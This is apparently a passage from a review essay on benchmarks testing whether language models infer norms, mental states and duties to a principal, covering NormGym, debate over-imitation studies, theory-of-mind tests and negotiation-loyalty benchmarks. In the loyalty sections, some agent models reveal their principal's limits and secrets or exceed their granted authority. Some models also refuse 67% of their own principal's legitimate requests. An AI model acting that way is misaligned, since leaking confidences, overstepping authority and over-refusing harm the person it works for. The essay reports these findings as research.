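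The rates also depended on the kind of norm. Norms that needed one local change, such as adding a symbol, averaged 61%, compared with 32% for those that concerned the whole message. Newcomers used a word at least a given number of times in 42% of cases, but an exact number of times in 17%. Some of these failures may have come from poor counting rather than failure to find the norm. Li and colleagues could separate the two in NormGym because they also told one model the norm, but Wynn and colleagues report no such control.

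The difficulty of the rule doesn't easily explain some differences. With direct edit, Qwen3 8B began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with the equally meaningless "zorbax" only 2% of the time. With the contrastive module, it included a star symbol 79% of the time but never a star emoji. Wynn and colleagues suggest that such gaps depend on how the model breaks up words, which templates it has already learned and which examples it happened to receive. The module's prompt may also have contributed to the second gap, since it includes an instruction for the editor to use plain text without special characters.

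### Copying the habits along with the norm

For the main test, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits from the same list of 48 behaviours. These habits did not affect who got a reply. Over-imitation here means copying behaviour that neither the task nor any norm requires. They measured it as the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied at least one habit.

Models that followed the norm better also copied the habits more, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The theory-of-mind and contrastive modules, which were meant to attend to sanctions, copied habits somewhat less but showed the same pattern.

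The rules that the modules wrote show that the errors come partly from mistaking habits for norms, not just from careless editing. In one community, the norm required a lightning-bolt emoji, and the members' habits were a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The theory-of-mind module inferred that every message must contain all four. It even assigned them functions, such as marking paragraphs with the lightning bolt and secondary points with the star. In another community, where the norm required a star, the contrastive module missed it and inferred that every message must contain "velmish".

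The modules had evidence against such rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member omits the star from 2% of messages if a norm requires it and from 95% if none does. One message without a star then lowers the odds of a star norm by a factor of almost 50. If only one member has the habit of using a star, almost every message from the other will lack one.

But the design also encourages over-imitation. The direct-edit prompt asks the model to make the message consistent with the members' communication patterns, so a module that copies a star is following instructions. Neither direct edit nor infer and edit receives any refused messages, so neither has evidence about sanctions.

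The contrastive module compares the newcomer's refused messages with the members' messages. The refused messages lack the lightning bolt, the star and "velmish", so this comparison can't show which omission led to the refusals. Comparing the newcomer's refused messages with its accepted ones would be more useful, as would comparing the two members with each other.

The theory-of-mind module has a different problem. It is prompted to check whether every message from the newcomer breaks the suspected rule, although Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that some may already comply. Once the newcomer has adopted the lightning bolt, it differs from the members mainly in their habits, so this check could lead the module away from the true norm and towards those habits. Wynn and colleagues also note that the module receives the members' messages without names, which makes it harder to notice that only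 one member uses a star.

The newcomer's own experience won't correct the mistake either. A message with all four marks always gets a reply, because it contains the lightning bolt. To learn which marks matter, the newcomer has to leave some out. Dropping one mark at a time would identify the required mark in four messages, because the members would refuse only the message without the lightning bolt. The newcomer has 50 questions in which to try this, but none of the modules is designed to run such tests.

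The measure may also exaggerate copying, because some of the habits are common words, such as "side", "result" and "consider", which a newcomer might use by chance. A run in which the members don't have the habits would show how often this happens. But chance can't explain a written rule that demands "velmish".

### When copying uses up the answer

Adding a star has no downside, so a newcomer might reasonably include one just in case. Wynn and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members habits that took many words to copy, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit.

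A sonnet has 14 lines of about eight words, so a newcomer that copied it would use more than half of the allowance before starting to answer. A newcomer that knew the sonnet was only a habit would leave it out and lose nothing.

Instead, both exam accuracy and norm-following fell steeply with almost every combination of module and model. Gemma 4 31B, which had followed norms best, lost more than half its score on both measures with every module. The combinations that had copied most in the first test dropped most. Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence that the models kept copying and ran out of room.

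This explanation is plausible but relies on an indirect measure. Long habits also make the norm harder to find, since a single lightning bolt is easier to miss in a transcript full of sonnets and numbered steps. A model that copied no sonnets might still miss the norm and lose access to the members' answers. Counting the copied sonnets or repeating the test without the word limit would show which explanation is right. If norm-following fell just as much without the limit, the drop couldn't be due to copying using up words.

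### What children copy

Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with children, who also over-imitate but are more selective. Psychologists use "over-imitation" slightly differently, to mean copying a step that is plainly unnecessary for the task, even if the child thinks it is a norm.

*Selective copying of the majority suggests children are broadly “optimal-” rather than “over-” imitators* (Evans, Laland and colleagues, 2017) tested 252 children aged four to six at British science centres. Most of the children watched a video in which four women each got a sticker out of a transparent puzzle box. Some of the women first slid a door on the box open and shut twice, which did nothing to release the sticker. The children then tried the box themselves.

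| Women who moved the door needlessly | Children who did so on their first try |
|---|---|
| All four | 86% |
| Three of four | 41% |
| One of four | 14% |
| No video | 16% |

The children copied the needless step when everyone did it, but one woman's habit had no visible effect on them. When the women disagreed, the one in the minority performed her method three times and the others once each, so the children always saw three demonstrations with the extra step and three without. They were still much more likely to copy the step when three people had each done it once than when one person had done it three times. A module that receives messages without names can't easily tell these two cases apart.

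Children also consider whether a step does damage. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), in *The Rationality of (Over)imitation*, describe a 2016 study they ran with two other colleagues, in which the needless step sometimes destroyed a valuable object belonging to someone else. Children copied the step significantly less often in those cases. They still copied it more when the experimenter presented the whole sequence as a convention than when the aim was just to get a result, so they seem to have weighed the supposed norm against the damage. They were also less likely to criticise someone else for leaving out a destructive step.

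Children who copy a needless step often know it is needless. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of children copied such a step at least once, and those who copied an action later rated it sillier than those who didn't. This suggests that they copied for social reasons, not because they misunderstood how the task worked. The debate modules seem to make a different kind of mistake, since they wrote that the community required the star and "velmish".

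The comparison with children is suggestive, but the tasks are very different. A child can see an object break, while a word limit is abstract and requires planning. The puzzle box had one needless step, while a debate transcript has many features that might matter. Keupp and colleagues also say that older children and adults sometimes copy needless steps even when this puts their goal at risk. Nobody has reported how children or adults would do in the debate, and their results would be the best standard for judging the models.

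### A shared habit in the simulated café

Li and colleagues ran a related test in NormGym and got a more encouraging result. They had GPT-5.6 Sol relearn eight norms on which it had passed every test, both in the café and in a new place, while all the other agents also followed a habit that nobody enforced. For norms about timing or movement, the other agents all left by the same door, and for norms about access or sharing space, they paused after every step.

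GPT-5.6 Sol again passed every test on six of the eight norms, and it never named the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, which forbade using a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the agents' habitual pauses as a sign that they were queueing and giving way to each other, and it missed the rule about the door.

The test used only norms that the model had already solved. Some of those successes may have been lucky, so a second run could include failures even without a new habit. If the model had an 80% chance of repeating each perfect score, it would miss at least two of the eight about half the time. A second run without the habit would have shown how much of the drop the habit caused. The eight norms are also easy for GPT-5.6 Sol. A habit might lower the score more when the norm is difficult and the model is still uncertain after 200 steps.

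Joint success is also a weak measure of copying, because a newcomer that paused after every step could still pass given enough time. When the habit was leaving by a certain door, the newcomer's instructions already specified which door to use, so it had little reason to copy the others. The model's written guesses are better evidence that it didn't mistake the habit for the norm.

### Why the results differ

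The two studies differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Debate | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Model that infers the norm | GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Norms | From a list of 48 | Eight that the model had already solved |
| Who has the habit | Individual members | All the other agents |
| Sanction | No answer to a whole message | A red X after a single move |
| Sanctions on others | None | Visible to everyone |
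| What counts as failure | Copying any habit | Breaking the norm or not finishing |

The studies disagree partly because they count different things as failure. A message with a lightning bolt, a star, "side" and "velmish" fails in the debate because it copies habits, but it would pass by NormGym's standard because it obeys the norm. The café newcomers might look worse if someone counted every needless pause. The results are therefore compatible, and NormGym's other findings agree with the debate's. The final guesses of Claude Opus 5, the best model in the café, contained many invented rules even though nobody had added a habit to mislead it.

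GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models in the debate modules, which could easily explain some of the difference. Within the debate modules, though, greater capability didn't solve the problem. Gemma 4 31B followed norms much better than the other two models, but the better followers also copied more. It may take a still stronger model to separate the two skills. Wynn and colleagues conclude that current AI systems can't tell enforced rules from other regularities, but tests of three fairly small models can't support so broad a claim.

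Sanctions in the café are also much easier to attribute, because a red X follows one of only five possible actions and the prompt explains that it marks a breach of the norm. If the newcomer ignores the habit by taking two steps in a row and no X appears, it has evidence that pausing isn't compulsory. A debate newcomer that puts every suspected mark into every message never gets this evidence.

A model might also copy more in text than in the café, even if it understood the norm equally well in both settings. Language models learn to continue text in the style of what came before, so a transcript full of stars makes another star more likely. In the café, copying a pause means choosing to wait, and each extra step slightly reduces the newcomer's reward.

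The debate should have had only one advantage, which is that its habit was personal. A personal habit is easier to rule out than one that everybody shares, and children hardly copied a habit that only one of four people had. The debate newcomers still copied more, which suggests that the models and the quality of the evidence matter more than this advantage. But the studies differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

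### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The simplest next step would be to use GPT-5.6 Sol for the debate modules and Gemma 4 31B in the café. If GPT-5.6 Sol did not copy habits in the debate, the smaller models would seem to be the main problem. If it copied them there but not in the café, the cause would more likely be the medium or the sanctions. Researchers could then test which of the two it was by changing only the refusal in the debate, for instance from "No response." to a mark beside the sentence that broke the norm, or by letting the newcomer watch the members refuse somebody else.

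The norms should be selected at random, including some that are hard for the models, and each should have a control run without habits. In some communities only one member should have the habit, and in others every member should have it. A model that copied only shared habits would be behaving much like the children at the puzzle box, while a model that copied individual and shared habits equally would be ignoring which members have the habit.

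The experiment should also ask the model a counterfactual question, which Wynn and colleagues suggest as a direction for future work: would the community have refused this message if one feature had been absent? Suppose the norm is to include a lightning bolt and the habit is to include a star. Four messages are enough to show what the model believes:

| Message contains | If it believes only the lightning bolt is required | If it believes both are required | If it believes only the star is required |
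|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning bolt and star | Reply | Reply | Reply |
| Lightning bolt | Reply | Refusal | Refusal |
| Star | Refusal | Refusal | Reply |
| Neither | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

Only the second and third messages distinguish the three beliefs. A newcomer that starts with neither mark and later adds both will have tried only the first and last messages, so its experience fits all three beliefs. The same questions would show whether a newcomer that adds a star thinks it has to or is being cautious, because a cautious newcomer would still predict a reply to the message with only a lightning bolt.

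A model might answer such questions correctly and still copy the star, so the experiment should also measure what it does. The experiment could use the definition in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, which counts an agent as sensitive to a sanction if adding a memory of someone being sanctioned for an act makes the agent less likely to do something similar in that situation. Researchers can give a language model such a memory by inserting one more exchange into its prompt.

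Researchers could insert a message that contains a star but no lightning bolt and show the members refusing it. A model that only imitates what it reads should use stars at least as often as before, because it has seen one more. A model that takes the refusal into account should become less confident that the star matters and look for something else the accepted messages have in common. Researchers could also let the model choose its next message freely. A model that understood the problem would send the lightning bolt without the star and see whether anyone answered.

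## Tests of mental-state reasoning, familiar norms and duties to a principal

The newcomers in the debate and the café had to find out what a community enforces, but the driver and the shop clerk have duties that come from a passenger or an employer, and an observer may never see a penalty for breaching them. Several other kinds of benchmark cover parts of this problem. Some test whether a model can infer what people believe and want, and others test whether it follows ordinary customs or stays loyal to the person it represents. The closest few test whether it can work out how far the other side in a negotiation will go.

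### Beliefs and goals in a household

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tests it with 225 scenes in which two simulated people move around a house. A model sees part of each scene on video, reads the rest, and answers multiple-choice questions about what the two people believe and want, which the scene never states.

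In one scene, Kevin asks Jessica where something is, and she sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it. She may be hindering him, or she may want to help but be mistaken. Shi and colleagues settle the other unknowns in the question so that it has only one good answer. They ask whether Jessica, if she knows what is in the cabinet, is helping Kevin, hindering him or indifferent to his goals.

A duty is never among the possible answers. If Jessica had promised to hide Kevin's birthday present, she would act in the same way, and the correct answer would still be that she is hindering him. A clerk who refuses a refund would also count as hindering the customer. A customer who never considered that the clerk might be following a policy would make the same mistake. But the question format would work well for testing inferences about duties. For example, "If the clerk would like to help, why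 does he refuse?" rules out unwillingness, so the observer must choose between a policy, a broken till and fear of the manager.

People answered 93.5% of the questions correctly on average, while the best general-purpose model in 2024 answered 56.4%. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report 58.6% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasons step by step. They argue that such tests mostly measure how well a model follows events. They had the model translate each story into a formal planning language, then used a simple program to track where everyone and everything was after each action. With this record in its prompt, Sonnet 4.5 scored 88.6%, and the much older GPT-4o rose from 41.8% to 88.8%.

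Their argument is convincing for most of the gap but not all. They examined 40 of GPT-4o's remaining failures on this benchmark and a similar one, and 27 came from faulty reasoning about beliefs or hypothetical situations despite a correct record.

An observer of the clerks also needs a good record of who refused what and who was watching. But the program in this method only checks whether an action is physically possible. It would treat a forbidden refund like a permitted one, so the model would still have to infer the policy.

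### Saying what someone knows and predicting what they will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories written with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The reader knows about the mould, but the story doesn't state whether Mary does. The model has to answer whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, once it is told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

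| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 was the newest of the 21 models tested and has several successors, so current models may do better.

The first column probably overstates the models' ability. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" gets every question right. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the test, scored higher on this question than OpenAI's o3-mini, which suggests that answering it correctly takes little understanding.

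The failures on the other two questions are harder to dismiss. A model that scores 25% on a two-way question, where guessing would score about 50%, is answering as if Mary knew what the reader knows. When Gu and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about Mary's awareness to the prompt, its score rose to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and 84.1% for judging it. The model had the right information but didn't use it without a reminder. The reminder worked less well for GPT-4o, which still judged only 42.2% of the actions correctly.

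None of the three questions is about a duty, but the same gap could affect tests of duties. A model might correctly suggest that a clerk who refuses a refund is following a policy, but then predict that his colleague will pay it, or call the clerk unkind. A test that only required the model to name the rule would miss both errors.

### Who heard what

FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, uses group conversations in which people leave, miss something and come back. The model reads the whole conversation, then has to infer what a particular person believes about the part they missed and list everyone who knows a given piece of information.

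A blog post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, describes a rerun of the test on newer models, using 174 of the 870 sets of questions. By the strictest measure, a model passes a set only if it answers every question correctly. GPT-5.5 passed 67.4% of the sets, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each passed more than 60%. The best score in 2023 was 12.3%. The rerun used a language model to grade the answers instead of the original scoring programs. This change may explain some of the improvement, but hardly most of it.

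The post gives the human score on the strict measure as 87.5%. Yi and colleagues say this figure is an average over single questions and that people do noticeably worse on the strict measure. If they are right, the best models are closer to people than the post suggests.

In the remaining errors, the models credit people with either too much knowledge or too little. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that someone who joined late knew what the others had discussed earlier, while GPT-5.5 did not count a listener as informed because he had never explicitly confirmed what he had learned. Some of the answers marked wrong are debatable. In one conversation, Collin greets Nina as if she were Elena, who had heard his story about a family tradition, and the model concluded that Collin thinks the person he is greeting knows the story.

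Keeping track of who heard what matters for inferring duties, because people can't knowingly follow a rule they haven't heard of. Suppose a manager announces a ban on late refunds while one clerk is on holiday, and he pays a late refund on his first day back. His refund isn't evidence against the ban, but an observer who forgot he was away would think it was. FANToM tests whether a model keeps track of such absences. However, its conversations are small talk and its questions are about what people know, so it doesn't test whether a model can infer what an absence implies about a rule.

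### Customs a model may already know

*NormAct*, the test in which AI planners usually ignored unstated norms, is closer to the subject because the planner's success depends on a norm. It has 550 simulated scenes with ordinary tasks, such as crossing a road or fetching an object. The planner receives a first-person picture and a task, and its score depends on the actions it plans.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of the trials but also followed the norm in only 20.3%. None of them ever washed a dish after using it or returned a shared object unless the prompt contained a hint. Further tests with Gemini 3 Pro compared different kinds of help:

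| What the prompt adds | Reaches the goal | Follows the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| The norm's broad category | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant objects and people | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| The norm itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing the scene helped almost as much as stating the norm, while general norms from a database hardly helped. This suggests that Gemini 3 Pro has learned the customs but doesn't recognize when they apply. But the description may also have acted as a hint, because its writer had already picked out the details that mattered. Nobody checked whether the database norms were relevant to the scenes.

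*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 1,853 questions about first-person videos of real activities. The model watches a clip, then picks the most appropriate next action from five options and the best justification for it. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the wish to help conflicts with the need to stay safe. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both answers right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

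Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 22.1%, slightly less than always choosing the same option would have scored. It therefore needed the video, but perhaps only to recognise which familiar custom applied. Neither benchmark requires a model to infer a norm from how people behave. A model trained on text saying that pedestrians should use crossings can plan to use one without seeing anybody cross the road. NormGym avoids this problem by using arbitrary norms.

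Researchers could also separate the two abilities with scenes in which people depart from the usual custom. For example, everyone in a canteen might leave their trays on the tables except one person, whom a member of staff tells off for carrying a tray away. A model that learned from the scene would leave its tray on the table, while one that relied on custom would still return it.

### Loyalty to one's own principal

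Language models can also be in the clerk's position, with duties to a principal. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which a model negotiates for a simulated person over matters such as a refund, a hospital bill or the sale of a used item. The prompt states the principal's limit, which offers need approval, and private facts that the model shouldn't reveal.

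Liu takes five duties from American agency law. The main score covers three of them: to accept nothing worse than the principal's limit, to stay within the authority granted, and to keep the principal's confidences. An episode counts as a success only if the model reaches the right outcome and breaches none of the three. The other two duties, candour and diligence, have separate scores.

The 17 open-weight models in the test succeeded in 6% to 75% of episodes, while a scripted agent that asked before accepting and never revealed anything private succeeded in 92%. Of the agreements the models made, 48% breached at least one of the three duties. The share of episodes in which a model revealed its principal's limit ranged from 2% to 80%. Revealing the limit hurt the principal, because the other side was programmed to offer exactly that limit and not improve on it.

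*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests a similar kind of loyalty but also penalises models for being too guarded. In one example, a woman selling a car asks her agent to keep her minimum price secret. The agent can fail by telling a buyer the minimum or by refusing to summarise the seller's own notes for her. Nine of the 13 models failed in at most 19.5% of cases, and three failed in more than half. Those three leaked a secret in only 3% of cases but refused a legitimate request in 67%, so a test that counted only leaks would have ranked them among the best.

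In both benchmarks, the model knows its duties from the start, and the score measures whether it keeps them. The customer at the refund desk instead sees what the clerk does and has to infer his duties. A model could be good at one task and bad at the other. For example, it might guard a car seller's minimum price perfectly but assume that a buyer who won't go above $11,000 is stingy, when the company he is buying for set that limit.

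SovereignNegotiation-Bench gives the other side hidden rules. A refund desk, for instance, has a maximum offer, which rises if the model produces evidence that counts under the desk's policy, such as a receipt from within the return period. The maximum may rise again if the model escalates the case. The model has to discover these rules through negotiation, but it is not asked what it thinks the policy is.

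In some episodes, the other side cites a legal or policy limit that doesn't exist. On average this barely changed how often models succeeded, but that doesn't show they recognised the bluff, because a model that believed it and settled for less would still count as successful if the deal respected its own principal's limit. In other episodes, an institution falsely claims that its offer is final and that there is nobody to escalate to. Models escalated anyway in 56% of these, but escalation is always possible in such episodes, so a model that escalated automatically would get a perfect score without reading the other side at all. To test whether a model can tell a real limit from a bluff, the benchmark would need some desks whose offer really was final. The model could also be asked after each episode how high the desk could have gone and which document would have raised its offer.

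### Estimating the other side's limit

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) directly tests whether a model can infer another negotiator's limit. Each of 13 language models negotiated a price in the same 1,800 simulated encounters. The other side was a program with a hidden limit, degree of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The model saw only the program's offers and messages, and had to estimate all three traits during the negotiation.

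The offers contain information about the limit because the program usually gives up a share of the distance that remains. For a seller, the rule is

new price = last price − λ × (last price − limit)

with some random noise added. Suppose that a seller asks for 100, then 90, then 84. If λ is constant and there is no noise, the second concession is 0.6 times the first, so λ is 0.4. A concession of 10 then means that the first price was 25 above the limit, which must be 75. In the benchmark, λ also depends on the seller's urgency and stance and on how much the model itself concedes, so two concessions aren't enough to find the limit. But an ideal observer's estimate should tend to improve as more offers arrive.

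Every frontier model's average error across the three traits stayed flat or increased over ten rounds. The errors ranged from 0.212 for Grok 4.20 to 0.271 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 0 is perfect. Most of the error came from misjudging the stance, so the average may hide some progress in estimating the limit. Negotiations that last ten rounds may also be harder to interpret than those that end early.

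Zhang and colleagues then gave some models the correct probabilities for all three traits, calculated with Bayes' rule. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and those of a near-optimal program, and 18% of the gap for Grok 4.20. As in SimpleToM, having the right beliefs did not ensure that models acted on them.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar problem when two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car. When the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer got a better deal and the seller a worse one. The seller's written reasoning showed that it understood the list, but the seller mostly used this information to accommodate the buyer. The seller didn't need to infer anything, so the experiment tests only how a model uses a belief.

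*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) tests whether a small model can infer from a negotiation how the other side ranks its priorities. The model assigns a probability to each of the six possible rankings. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between these probabilities and the truth, was 0.114, compared with 0.139 for treating all six as equally likely. This improvement is small, about the same as always giving the correct ranking a probability of 25% instead of 17%.

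These tests concern what the other side wants or how far it will go, but not whether a duty explains either. In TERMS-Bench, the seller's limit is the price at which a sale stops being worthwhile for it. A seller whose employer forbade any price below 75 could make the same offers. A buyer who only wants to predict the next offer can ignore the difference, but a supervisor may be able to lift an employer's limit, and the same seller may accept less when working for somebody else.

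### One agent, several principals

To test whether a model can infer a mandate, researchers could show it the same agent working for different principals, just as an observer can compare the driver's trips with and without his passenger. Suppose an agent at a refund desk never pays more than £50. His employer may have set that limit, or he may simply be cautious. If other employers have no such limit and other agents aren't cautious, the two explanations lead to these predictions for a £60 claim:

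| New encounter | The employer set the limit | The agent is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent, same employer | Refuses | Refuses |
| Same agent, different employer | Pays | Refuses |
| Different agent, same employer | Refuses | Pays |
| Different agent, different employer | Pays | Pays |

Only the second and third encounters distinguish the explanations. A benchmark that kept each agent with one employer would test only the first encounter, where a model that mistook the limit for caution would do as well as one that recognized the limit.

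The researchers should assign limits to employers and caution to agents at random. Otherwise strict employers might have the most cautious agents, and a model could score well without distinguishing an employer's limits from an agent's caution. Some agents should have both reasons to refuse, and some refusals should have another cause, such as a payment system that is down. The limits should also be arbitrary, like NormGym's norms.

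The agents should also differ in what they say about their reasons. Some could cite a real policy, some could invent one, and some could be under orders not to discuss theirs. Asking the model for its beliefs before and after an agent's statement would show how much it trusts what the agent says.

The test should score beliefs, predictions and actions separately, since models often have the right belief but fail to use it. For the action, the model could decide whether to ask for a supervisor, which makes more sense if the employer set the limit than if the payment system is down. Because the researchers would know every limit and how each agent chooses, they could also calculate what an ideal observer would believe, as Zhang and colleagues did. They would then not have to penalise a model for being unsure when the evidence was ambiguous.

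The loyalty benchmarks could supply some of the material. Their prompts specify each principal's limits and secrets, and their transcripts record how the agents behaved. Researchers could show a second model only the agent's messages to the other side and ask it to infer the agent's instructions. They would have to remove transcripts in which the agent states its limit outright, because the second model could simply repeat it.

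The driver's duty would be harder to test than the refund agent's, because no other driver owes it to this passenger. The only encounters available for the test would be those in which the same driver carries someone else or nobody.
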